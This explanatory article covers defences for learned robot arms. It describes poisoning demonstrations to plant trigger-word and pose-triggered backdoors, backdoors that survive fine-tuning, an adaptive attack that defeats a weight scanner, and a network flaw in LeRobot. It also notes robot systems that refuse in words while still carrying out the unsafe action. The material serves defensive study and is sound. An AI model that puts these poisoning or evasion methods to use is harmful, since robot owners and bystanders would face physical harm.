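# Countermeasures for securing AI robots

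## How learned robots are attacked and where defences are placed

A learned robot uses a trained model, rather than rules written by engineers, for perception, planning or movement. Older industrial arms repeat trajectories that a programmer fixed in advance, or compute their motion from equations describing the arm and its surroundings. Those methods work well on a factory line but badly in a house, where nobody can write down every object and position beforehand. Learned robots train on examples instead, so there is more to protect: the examples, the model trained on them, the computers that run it, and the companies that supply and update all of this. Someone who tampers with any of these may be able to change how the robot moves.

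### From a demonstration to a motor command

The owner of a small robot arm clamped to a kitchen table might want it to pick up toy bricks and put them in a box. In this example, the arm is an SO-101, an open design with six degrees of freedom and parts that cost about 225 euros. It runs on LeRobot, an open-source library from Hugging Face. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the library handles every stage from recording to motor control.

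The owner first shows the SO-101 arm what to do by moving a second, "leader" arm by hand, which the SO-101 follows. The software records the camera images, the joint positions and a written description of the task. Each recording is called an episode. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) collected 50 episodes for a task involving a brick and a box, ten from each of five starting positions.

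A model learns more from fifty episodes if it has already trained on other people's, so the owner downloads SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, and continues training it on the new recordings. SmolVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images, a written instruction and, in this case, joint positions, and outputs robot actions. A VLA is one type of policy, which is any trained model that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction it receives, into its next action.

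People the owner has never met have already shaped this policy. Shukor and colleagues trained it on 481 datasets, about 22,900 episodes, that members of the public had uploaded to Hugging Face. They chose the datasets by type of robot, number of episodes, general quality and frame coverage, but not by who made a recording or why. Many of the task descriptions were vague or missing, so the team had another model write new ones from sample frames. Training without the public data lowered the average score from 78.3 to 51.7 per cent on three tasks with the SO-100, the SO-101's predecessor. Cadene and colleagues report that by September 2025 more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format.

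The model learns by imitating demonstrations. The software mixes a sequence of demonstrated actions A with random noise ε in some proportion τ to give τA + (1 − τ)ε, and feeds the mixture to the model together with features of the images and the instruction. The model is trained to output ε − A, the difference between the noise and the real actions, by reducing the squared error of that output. In use, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves a sequence of actions resembling the demonstrations. Because the error measures only distance from the recorded actions, a careless or malicious recording counts as much as a good one.

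The trained policy controls the arm in short bursts. At 30 camera frames a second, each control step lasts 33 milliseconds, and SmolVLA predicts 50 actions at a time, or about 1.7 seconds of movement. In Shukor and colleagues' tests on real arms, the arm finished all 50 actions before taking new images. Cadene and colleagues found that a prediction takes 99 milliseconds on a fast graphics card and about two seconds on a laptop's ordinary processor. LeRobot therefore allows the policy to run on a separate, faster computer, which receives the images over a network and sends back the actions, and the motors move to whatever positions they receive.

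### Four layers, and an attack on each

The data layer of this arm consists of the demonstrations and any logs the arm records later. The algorithm layer consists of the policy and the programs that check its plans and outputs. The platform layer, beneath these, consists of computers, chips and message software. On many larger robots, the message software is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which is open source and lets a robot's programs exchange messages. The ecosystem layer includes everything outside the house: cloud services, suppliers, updates, and the law that binds the companies behind them.

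The typical attack on data is poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A contributor to a shared dataset could try this on the kitchen arm without going near it. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) reports tests of such an attack on a real SO-101, using trigger words in the instruction.

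At the algorithm layer, the attacker manipulates what the robot senses rather than its training. An adversarial input is an image, object, sound or sensor signal designed to make a model produce a wrong output, such as a printed patch lying beside the bricks. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", the security field's term for a structured survey), Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which even a small patch sharply reduced the success of VLAs in both digital and physical tests.

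Attacks on the platform need no knowledge of machine learning. For example, an attacker can target the link between the arm and its faster computer. NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that LeRobot's policy server and robot client accepted data over unauthenticated, unencrypted channels and unpacked it unsafely. Anyone able to reach the software over the network could run their own code on it. The Hacker News (2026) gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Attackers can also get in over Bluetooth, as in the takeover of Unitree's G1 humanoid that Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes.

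The clearer cases for the ecosystem layer come from other household robots. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller and found that his credentials also gave him access to the live cameras, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. The fault was in DJI's cloud service, and the company fixed it with two updates in February 2026. In October, Azdoufal found a bigger fault at another robot maker, Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could access 13 million conversations across what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet.

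An attack rarely stays in the layer where it enters. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces three routes to physical harm. In the first, a laser pulse aimed at a distance sensor makes the robot detect a phantom obstacle and brake hard. In the second, an unauthorised program joins the robot's internal message network and sends a false speed setting, which drives a motor past its safe range. The third and longest route starts with a poisoned recording in a shared training set, which leaves a backdoor in the robot's policy. The harm occurs when the trigger appears, long after the tampering and far from where it happened. The paper states that these routes are illustrations, not a complete classification.

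### What differs from an attack on a chatbot

Robots and chatbots both face poisoned data, adversarial inputs and stolen credentials, but a robot that drops a glass dish does damage that can't be ignored like a harmful paragraph. Because physical actions are typically irreversible, Feng and colleagues treat recovery after a failure as a separate requirement from robustness. For the same reason, Gong and colleagues object to defences that wait for signs of trouble, and they add that exposed camera data is hard to retract.

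A robot's words are also a poor guide to its movements. Gong and colleagues list, among other weaknesses, a system that refuses a request in words while the robot carries out the unsafe action anyway. Whether a movement is harmful also depends on the setting. The same motor commands can swing an arm safely over an empty table or dangerously when a child is leaning across it, and a filter for forbidden text cannot detect the difference.

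A defence that works for a chatbot may be too slow for a robot arm. A check on every command to the kitchen arm's motors has to finish within the 33-millisecond control step, and a second model as slow as SmolVLA would take three times that long even on the fast graphics card. A check on a whole 50-action prediction can take longer if the software computes the next prediction while the arm is still executing the last one. But that check uses images taken before the movement began, and the child may have arrived since. Encryption, authentication and inspection can all add delay, and Feng and colleagues warn that delay can itself be dangerous in real-time control.

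### Security terms common to all the layers

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. If a publisher lists a model's hash and the owner's computer computes the same value from the downloaded copy, the copy matches the listed model. An intruder who can replace the model on the website can probably replace the listed hash too. Digital signatures address this problem by having the publisher use a secret key to compute a value from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check which key holder approved the file and that it has not changed since. Neither technique shows that the contents are good, and a poisoned dataset signed by its contributor will still pass the signature check.

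Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and access control decides what that user, program or device may do. The cases above show why people should not confuse the two. LeRobot's network link had no authentication, so it accepted data from anyone. DJI's cloud service checked Azdoufal's credentials, which were genuine, but failed to limit him to his own vacuum, so a stronger password would not have protected the other 7,000 owners.

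Prevention stops an attack from taking effect. For example, a robot arm's computer can refuse to load an unsigned model. Detection means noticing an attack or its symptoms, which protects nobody unless a response follows. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a robot's plans, actions or messages and raises an alarm or intervenes. It counts as detection, although a monitor that blocks a bad command in time also prevents the harm.

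A detector can raise a false alarm when there is no attack, or miss a real one. Making it more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, which is a particular problem for robots because they act so often. At 30 commands a second, a monitor that checks every command on the kitchen arm performs 108,000 checks an hour. If one check in a thousand raises a false alarm, the arm stops 108 times an hour. Checking each 50-action prediction instead would reduce that to about two stops an hour at the same rate. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a sudden brake can make a robot drop its load.

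Robots also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, which makes attacks even harder to detect because odd behaviour is only weak evidence of one. Without any attack, SmolVLA scored 90 per cent on the brick task with bricks in familiar positions, but only 50 per cent with bricks in new ones.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A patch detector may catch every patch in an old collection but miss one that its maker tested against that detector. Results against fixed attacks therefore tend to overstate how well a defence works. Gong and colleagues point to a related weakness in monitors built from language models: if the monitor and the robot's planner are the same kind of model, one attack may defeat both. They prefer monitors that fail in different ways from the policy they monitor.

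### Where researchers have put their defences

Gong and colleagues surveyed papers on robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that include VLAs. They searched Google Scholar, the main engineering and computing libraries, and the leading security and robotics conferences, then followed citations in both directions. This produced 290 candidate papers, of which 118 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant work and screened titles, abstracts and full texts. The final set, last updated in June 2026, has 96 papers.

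They coded each paper in two passes. In the first, they recorded the threat, target system, method and tests that the paper reported. In the second, they sorted this information into common categories: the part of the robot, the stage of its life, the mechanism, the access that an attacker or defender needs, and the effect. At least two of them independently reviewed the cases that could fall in more than one layer. They describe the set as representative but not exhaustive, and their search terms changed as they went. Counts taken from it therefore indicate where effort has gone but are not a complete tally.

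Gong and colleagues use four layers, which run outward from the foundation model to the embodied system (a single robot with its sensing, planning, movement and internal messages), the supporting ecosystem of networks, clouds and suppliers, and governance. Feng and colleagues work up from the hardware through physical interaction, system and middleware, and algorithm and decision, to cloud–edge and data. They split the platform in two and leave law out of scope. The two schemes disagree most about poisoned data. Gong and colleagues put it in the innermost layer because they class it as tampering with the model, while Feng and colleagues put it in the outermost because they trace it to the shared training set. A separate data layer avoids this choice and makes room for defences that inspect recordings before any model exists.

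Gong and colleagues find that defences usually act at the layer where harm appears rather than the layer where it begins. In their tables, ten of the eleven security defences for the robot itself are guardrails that operate while it is running, and several of those were built to catch ordinary failures rather than attacks. The one defence they list under supply-chain verification is a second language model that compares the robot's commands with the user's instruction just before execution. It adds substantial delay and does not examine suppliers or delivered files.

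A late check can stop a dangerous movement whatever its cause. Feng and colleagues want responses organised around the last point before a command reaches the motors. Gong and colleagues object that blocking the movement leaves the cause in place. If a monitor stops the kitchen arm from swinging at someone, the poisoned policy is still loaded and will produce the same command again, so the monitor has to succeed every time. The two positions are compatible if someone uses the time gained by the late check to find and replace the bad model. This requires records of where the model and its data came from, which Gong and colleagues report are often missing.

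They also complain that many papers claim a defence preserves the robot's normal performance, but few measure the loss. For the kitchen arm, a drop in success rate from 90 to 80 per cent on familiar bricks would roughly double the failures on days when nobody attacks it, and a robot that sees or moves less well can be dangerous even without an attack. The survey's tables rate the performance loss from most defences as low or medium, but because so few papers publish figures, those ratings are weak evidence that the losses are small.

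## Poisoned demonstrations and records of where robot data came from

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Stefan Bühler and Mark Schutera report that three poisoned recordings among 323 were enough to let a single word disable a real robot arm. They used the same SO-101 arm and SmolVLA policy as the owner in the kitchen example, so their results apply fairly directly to that owner. An attacker only needs to add recordings to a dataset that someone else will train on and, later, get the trigger word into an instruction.

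### Three poisoned episodes and a real arm

An operator recorded 400 episodes, each 15 seconds long, of the arm moving a blue brick onto a black square. Bühler and Schutera trained a base model on 320 of them and held back 80 for testing. They then trained three copies of the base model further, each on the 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. They tested each copy 120 times on the real arm, 30 times with an ordinary instruction and 90 times with the trigger word somewhere in the instruction. A test counted as a success if the brick was in the square within 30 seconds.

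When instructions included the trigger word, the unpoisoned model succeeded in 27.8 per cent of attempts, the model trained on one poisoned episode in 6.7 per cent (six of 90), and the model trained on three in none. The unpoisoned model succeeded about 50 per cent of the time with ordinary instructions, so the strange word alone cut its success rate by nearly half. The poison's effect should therefore be measured from 27.8 per cent rather than 50 per cent.

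With ordinary instructions, all three models' success rates stayed near 50 per cent, and an owner who never used the trigger word would see nothing wrong. But each model made only 30 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about a third and two thirds, and the test could have missed a modest drop.

With three poisoned episodes in the training data, the trigger word made the arm lock into one fixed pose, which anybody would notice. With only one, the arm still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the job. Bühler and Schutera scored how closely each model's predicted movements matched the held-out recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with one poisoned episode scored 0.94 both with and without the trigger word. An owner watching the arm fail would probably blame the cameras or the training.

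The experiment covers one task, one policy, one robot and one trigger word. The biggest unknown, which Bühler and Schutera leave open, is whether an attacker needs more poisoned episodes as the dataset grows. They calculate that if poison has to make up about 1 per cent of a dataset, an attacker would need some 230 episodes to affect the 22,900 public ones used to train SmolVLA. But they also cite research in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough for language models of very different sizes. If robot policies behave the same way, a small fixed number of poisoned episodes may be enough for a dataset of any size.

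Other teams have backdoored robot policies using different triggers. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger and reports more than 90 per cent attack success across five policies, including SmolVLA, on an SO-101 arm. Someone has to set that pose, and the paper suggests a maintenance technician could. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 1 per cent of the demonstrations for a larger policy, OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy then did what the attacker wanted in 86.4 per cent of triggered runs and still completed 95.2 per cent of normal ones. The attacker in this study also controls how the model is trained, so the result applies more to downloaded models than to shared recordings.

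### Why spot checks miss bad episodes

Suppose a careful owner opens 30 of the 323 episodes at random. The inspection misses all three bad ones if each of them falls among the 293 that stay unopened. The chance of that is

(293 × 292 × 291) / (323 × 322 × 321) ≈ 0.75.

So the owner finds nothing three times out of four. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad episode, the owner must inspect 204 of the 323. If only one episode is bad, the owner must inspect 307.

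The owner of a dataset this small can reasonably watch every episode, since 323 episodes of 15 seconds come to 81 minutes of video. For shared datasets, the number of inspections needed depends heavily on the open question about scale. If 1 per cent of 22,900 episodes are bad, about 300 random inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only three are bad, the same chance requires about 14,500. Careful review is also slower than playback. In tests described below, trained operators needed nearly two minutes per episode, so 14,500 inspections would take about 475 hours.

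This arithmetic also depends on the inspector recognising a bad episode on sight. The bad episodes in Bühler and Schutera's experiment were crude, and an inspector who opened one would probably notice the problem. Guo and colleagues chose starting poses that differed as little as possible from the normal one, and an inspector could easily mistake these for ordinary variation.

After finding one bad episode, an inspector still has to find the others, because one is enough to do damage. The inspector needs to know who supplied the episode, what else came from the same source, and which models have already trained on it. That information is the episode's provenance: where it came from, who changed it and how.

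### How to build a signed record

The record starts with a hash of each episode. The hash has to cover the whole episode, including the video, joint positions, actions and written instruction. A hash of the video alone would leave the instruction unprotected, and in Bühler and Schutera's experiment the trigger was in the instruction.

The contributor's software then combines the hashes in a tree. It joins the hashes of two neighbouring episodes and hashes the result:

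parent = H(left hash, right hash).

It does the same with each pair of parents, and so on up, until one top hash remains. Changing one word in an episode changes that episode's hash and every hash above it, including the top one. For 323 episodes, the tree has nine levels of pairing, so anyone who has the top hash can check that an episode belongs to the dataset by using at most nine neighbouring hashes, without downloading the other 322 episodes. For 22,900 episodes, the check needs at most 15 neighbouring hashes.

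Next, the contributor signs the top hash with a secret key. One signature then covers every episode.

People rarely train on unedited recordings, so the record of where the data came from must include every change. The SmolVLA team, for example, had a model rewrite many of the public task descriptions, and a contributor's signature on the original text does not cover the new version. Whoever makes an edit stores the new version beside the old one, notes what changed, and signs it. Whoever trains a policy records the top hash of the dataset, the hash of the starting model and the version of the training code, then hashes and signs the finished weights together with this information.

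Finally, the robot's computer recomputes the hash of the weights and checks the signature before loading them. An intruder who controls that computer could turn off the check, so some robots anchor it in hardware.

Official advice for organisations that use AI includes most of these steps. The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* (2025) with partners including the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not quietly delete from. It also recommends quantum-resistant signatures for the original data and for each revision, which the person who made the revision should sign. Whoever starts a training run should first check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

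The agencies also want suppliers of foundation models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. Because of the word "known", a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign such a statement.

### Finding every affected model

With this record, a team that learns of a bad episode can use its hash to find every dataset version that contains it, then every training run that used those versions, and then the weights each run produced. The team repeats the search for any policy fine-tuned from those weights. It can then withdraw the affected models, remove the episode and retrain from the latest unaffected model. It should also check everything else signed with the same key as the episode.

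The search has to include later generations because further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called INFUSE, which plants a backdoor in parts of a model that fine-tuning barely changes. After clean fine-tuning, the trigger still cut the policy's success to zero on all four sets of tasks. The owner of the kitchen arm therefore can't count on 50 recordings of bricks to remove a backdoor from a downloaded policy.

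A good record also limits how much work a team has to repeat. Bühler and Schutera trained their base model for 100,000 steps on clean episodes and introduced the poison only in the 40,000 steps that followed. A team whose records showed this could keep the base model and repeat only the last stage, but without records it would have to suspect both stages.

### RoboLineage, a record kept in practice

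*RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps much of this record for robotics teams. The system stores a hash with each item and freezes the chosen episodes in a "dataset lock" before training. It links the trained policy to that lock, its parent policy and the code version. AI agents review each recorded run, judge whether the task succeeded, and recommend whether to train on it. Fixed rules check the format of the agents' output, and people inspect doubtful cases.

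Its developers tested the review on 500 recorded runs covering 25 tasks. Experts had rejected 194 of the runs, and the system let 2.1 per cent of these, about four, into the training set. A vision-language model that simply watched the videos let in 16 per cent. The agents' decisions matched the experts' in 482 of the 500 runs before any operator intervened.

The developers also had RoboLineage and an expert team each choose 60 of the same 100 demonstrations for each of eight tasks. Policies trained on RoboLineage's selections succeeded in 92.7 per cent of trials, compared with 93.1 per cent for the experts' selections, a difference of a few trials in total. In a separate comparison, the time people spent on a batch of 30 runs fell from 130 minutes to 54, most of which went on physically collecting the data. The model calls cost $11.60 a batch, and the provenance record added only 0.09 per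 cent to storage.

But RoboLineage was built to manage data, not to resist an attacker. The 194 rejected runs were ordinary bad recordings, not ones designed to fool the reviewer, so the 2.1 per cent figure doesn't show what share of poisoned episodes would get through. Hashes alone also protect little against an intruder who can overwrite them. The developers tested the whole system at once and did not measure what the provenance records contribute on their own.

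### What the public tools cover

Public tools for signing models are more developed than those for signing robot data. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) announced a model-signing specification in June 2025, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. OpenSSF says the accompanying software works with models of any format and size. The software accepts ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates, or Sigstore, an open-source service that ties a signature to an online identity.

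Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the software writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model and can include details such as the dataset used. When there are few files, a flat list like this does the same job as a hash tree. To check a model, the user names the signer they expect, as in the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. They need to do this because a valid signature from an unknown signer is no reason to trust the model.

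OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a public hub, deploys it, or uses it as the starting point for another model, as the owner does when fine-tuning SmolVLA. In October 2025, the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classed the software as alpha.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but does not cover where the training data came from. A manifest can name a dataset, but only as the signer describes it. OpenSSF plans to extend its signatures to datasets. A presentation at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, described listing models, datasets and related files in one manifest, so that a team could find which models had been trained on a poisoned dataset before deploying any of them.

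Hugging Face and LeRobot already provide some of the tools for tracking where data came from. Hugging Face keeps each dataset in a repository run by Git, a version-control program that builds its own hash tree over the files in every version. LeRobot can load a specific version, so a team can record exactly what it trained on. Contributors can sign their changes but don't have to. Bühler and Schutera complain that the open robotics community relies on shared datasets with no guarantee that contributors are honest.

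### What a signature cannot show

Signing the three poisoned episodes would not have changed Bühler and Schutera's results, because every check from the dataset to the finished weights would still have passed. A signature becomes useful once someone knows an episode is bad, because it links the episode to a key and to everything else that key signed. An attacker can weaken that link by using a new account and key for each upload.

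Hashes work much better against tampering after publication. NSA and its partners describe image datasets made up of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses expire, and an attacker can buy them and replace the pictures, in one case for as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the replacement doesn't match and the user discards it. The same check would detect changes made to a robot episode between the contributor and the trainer.

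The record is also reliable only if the trainer is honest. A signature proves who signed the record, but not that the weights came from the listed data. Someone who plants a backdoor directly in the weights can sign the weights and attach a list of clean episodes.

Guo and colleagues point to one possible check on false records, in which the publisher of a dataset plants a harmless backdoor in it as a watermark. The publisher could then test whether a policy had trained on the data by putting the robot's arm in the trigger pose and checking for the expected movement. This might expose a trainer who left the dataset off the list. However, it could not show that the listed datasets were clean, and it involves deliberately adding hidden behaviour to a robot.

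### Filtering the demonstrations

A signature doesn't show whether a recording's content is malicious, so someone must also inspect the recordings. The NSA and its partners recommend using anomaly detection to remove statistical outliers before training, and cleaning the data again before each later round of training or fine-tuning. They acknowledge that filtering out malicious data is still a best-effort process and that they can't yet prescribe exact methods.

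There is little evidence on poisoned robot demonstrations. RoboLineage has the most detailed figures, but they cover accidental mistakes. If its reviewers caught poisoned episodes at the same rate, they would stop all three episodes in a three-episode attack about 94 per cent of the time. In an attack with 230 poisoned episodes, about five would get through. Whether those five would be harmless among 22,900 episodes again depends on whether the damage is determined by the proportion of bad data or the number of bad episodes.

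The rate is likely to be lower against a competent attacker. Quality filters check for failed grasps, missing frames and jerky movement, but some backdoors train the robot to do the wrong task well, for example by picking up a different object from the one in the instruction. A recording of such a task can show a smooth, successful grasp, so a filter would have to compare the movement with the instruction to detect the poisoning. Bühler and Schutera list dataset auditing and the detection of abnormal movements in training data as future work, and they don't know how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect.

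The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, which they say works only when those examples are few. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the model learned the backdoor even though clean episodes outnumbered poisoned ones by more than 100 to 1. If a fixed number of poisoned episodes is enough to create a backdoor, adding clean data will not help much.

### Scanning models for backdoors

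A scanner looks for the backdoor in the trained model, so it can help an owner who has no access to the training data. Some scanners examine the weights before anyone runs the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that can identify part of a trigger phrase from a language model's weights alone. This method would suit a backdoor triggered by a word, like Bühler and Schutera's, but the experiments used language models, not robot policies. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked cut its success to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor.

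Defences have so far had discouraging results on robot policies. Fu and colleagues tried a method that audits the weights and resets the suspicious ones. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, BadVLA, an attack whose trigger is a visible patch, still destroyed 99.9 per cent of the policy's normal success, and INFUSE destroyed 60.1 per cent. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them left the figure at 100 per cent for both attacks. Guo and colleagues' starting-pose attack also survived image compression and fine-pruning, which removes little-used parts of a model and then retrains it.

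Fu and colleagues had more success with a scanner that watches the model's internal values while it works. Their detector, TrustVLA, divides the camera image into patches. For each patch it converts the model's internal values into an amount of evidence S, and from that computes an uncertainty

u = V / (S + V),

where V is the size of the model's vocabulary. In a normal scene the uncertainty varies from patch to patch. When a trigger is present it becomes nearly the same everywhere. The detector combines this with two related signs into a single score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold set on clean runs. It then covers small regions of the image, up to about 6 per cent of it, looking for one whose removal brings the score back to normal. If it finds one, it paints over that region and lets the policy continue. If it doesn't, it goes into a fail-safe mode.

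TrustVLA cut the average loss to 7.0 per cent for the BadVLA attack and 2.2 per cent for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. On a real robot arm, a purple block used as the trigger reduced two tasks to one success in 30 attempts. With TrustVLA, the arm succeeded 15 and 24 times out of 30, close to the 17 and 28 that the same policy reached with no trigger in view.

The detector looks for compact visual triggers, so it does not cover trigger words. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a related defence that removes suspicious parts of the image outside the task area. This defence also misses some triggers, such as those on the workpiece itself.

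A later comparison shows that detection rates depend heavily on the type of attack. *TMT* (2026) introduces a detector that learns from clean runs what the model's inputs normally look like and how its internal values normally change from one layer to the next. It raises an alarm when either differs too much from what it predicted. The table gives the percentage of triggered runs that this detector and TrustVLA caught, both on tasks used during setup and on new ones.

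| Attack | TMT, familiar tasks | TMT, new tasks | TrustVLA, familiar tasks | TrustVLA, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch makes the robot fail (BadVLA) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Box redirects the robot to another goal | 95.4 | 83.4 | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| Word and red dot open the gripper | 100 | 73.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

TrustVLA does poorly on the last two attacks even on familiar tasks, so new tasks are not its main difficulty. In tests of the attack that redirects the robot, it also raised false alarms in about half of the clean runs on new tasks, compared with 8.6 per cent for TMT. TMT's developers ran the comparison and adapted the rival methods to it, so other teams may get different figures.

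TMT's own results on new tasks depend on its having already detected a triggered run on a familiar task. Only then can the part that monitors changes between layers select which layer to monitor. The other part alone caught only 15.2 per cent of the gripper attacks on new tasks, so an owner who has never experienced an attack would start with this weaker protection.

TMT is also slow. On new tasks, it detected the gripper attack an average of 5.7 predictions after the trigger appeared. If the kitchen arm had the same delay and finished each 1.7-second burst of movement before making another prediction, more than nine seconds would pass before detection, long enough for the arm to drop whatever it was holding. A check on the planned movement itself could act sooner.

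On a real robot arm with two new tasks, TMT caught every run in which the trigger redirected the robot, with no false alarms, and so did a much simpler novelty detector from 2018 that used only the robot's state. TrustVLA caught none. Simple methods may give owners a good deal of protection in a fixed setting, though two tasks are a small test.

None of these experiments tested a word alone as the trigger. A filter that removes strange words from instructions would stop the nonsense word that Bühler and Schutera used, but not the gripper attack in the table, which uses the ordinary word "carefully". Bühler and Schutera also cite research in which cleaning up the instructions was not enough to stop backdoors made for robot policies.

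Defenders may be able to remove a known backdoor from a policy without retraining it from scratch. *TMT* trains a copy of the poisoned policy to act in triggered scenes as the original acts in clean ones. Success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92.2 and 95.5 per cent, and normal performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary. The method needs matching scenes with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know what the trigger is. A team that can trace the poisoned episodes can remove them and retrain without knowing the trigger.

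## Adversarial training of vision-language-action models

A printed patch in the camera's view can make a robot fail even when its training data and model are clean. In simulated tests of SmolVLA, the kitchen arm's policy, the success rate on ten long tasks fell from 41.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent when a patch appeared ten times during each run, according to Horiba, Aoki and colleagues in *Detect and Suppress* (2026).

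Adversarial training means altering a model's inputs so that it fails, and then training it to act correctly on the altered inputs. This happens before the robot starts work, so it does not slow the robot's actions. Adversarial training is not designed to remove backdoors planted in the training data.

### The min-max objective

Researchers usually write adversarial training as one problem inside another:

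min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here f is the policy and θ is its weights. The input x is a camera image with its instruction, and y is the action in the demonstration. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of allowed changes. S might contain every change that shifts each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or every pattern that fits in a small square. The loss L measures how far the policy's action is from y, and E is the average over the training examples.

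The inner step keeps the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. There are too many possible changes to try them all, so the software calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. It then moves the change back into S if it falls outside, and repeats these steps. This search is called projected gradient descent. The outer step keeps the change fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input.

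Training covers only changes in S, so good training results are weak evidence that the policy will withstand changes outside it. Even within S, a search of a few steps can miss the worst change, which an attacker with more time may find.

Adversarial training predates VLAs. Madry and colleagues set out the min-max objective for image classifiers in 2017, with projected gradient descent as the inner step. In the same year, Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, where one policy learned a task while an adversary learned to disrupt it. That approach needs a simulator that shows what happens after each disturbance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RobustVLA* that VLAs usually learn from fixed recordings, which don't show how to recover from disturbances that weren't recorded.

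### Retraining the encoder against patches

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh et al., 2025) applies adversarial training to the visual encoder of OpenVLA, an open policy that uses a single fixed camera. The encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors, one for each small region. A language model, which the defence leaves unchanged, then produces an action from these vectors and the instruction.

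The training loss is

a‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − a)‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²,

averaged over the images. E₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and E is the copy being trained. The image is v, and v ⊕ δ is the same image with a patch δ pasted over a small square of it. The first term keeps the new encoder's output on clean images close to what the language model already expects. The second makes its output on a patched image resemble the original encoder's output on the clean one. The weight a is 0.5, so both terms count equally.

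Each training step starts with a batch of images and their instructions. The software first changes the patch's pixel values by a step of 2/255 in the direction that makes the patch more harmful. It scores harm by how far the patch shifts the image vectors and how much it changes their match with the words of the instruction. Next, it pastes the patch into the images and computes the loss from the original encoder's vectors for the clean images and the new encoder's vectors for both the clean and patched images. Finally, it adjusts the new encoder's weights to lower the loss.

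The patch then carries over to the next batch and grows more harmful. After 1,000 steps the software discards it and starts again from random noise, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern. This is a loose version of the min-max objective, because the software updates the patch only once per batch, and the score it raises by changing the patch is not the loss it lowers by training the encoder.

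The loss contains no robot actions, so training never runs the large language model that chooses them. Training should therefore take much less compute than retraining the whole policy, although Xu and colleagues do not report GPU hours. Their settings allow up to 50,000 steps of 16 images each, which comes to 800,000 image presentations and about 50 new patches. A policy with a different encoder would need its own training run.

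The team tested OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites of simulated tasks. Spatial varies where objects are, Object varies which objects appear, Goal varies what the robot must do with them, and Long has tasks with many stages. Each suite has ten tasks, and the policy attempted each task 50 times with each of three random seeds. Each patch covered 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about 5 per cent of its area.

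The encoder was trained only on EDPA, the team's own patch attack. The tests also included random-noise patches and two older attacks, UPA and UADA, which search for patches that push the policy's actions away from the correct ones. The table gives success rates in per cent, converted from the paper's failure rates.

| Patch in view | Average without defence | Average with defence | Spatial, with defence | Object, with defence | Goal, with defence | Long, with defence |
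|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 77.2 | 51.0 |
| Random noise | 53.3 | 72.9 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 49.8 |
| EDPA | 0.0 | 34.2 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| UPA | 2.6 | 38.6 | 53.4 | 56.1 | 31.7 | 13.3 |
| UADA | 2.6 | 21.7 | 34.6 | 41.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 |

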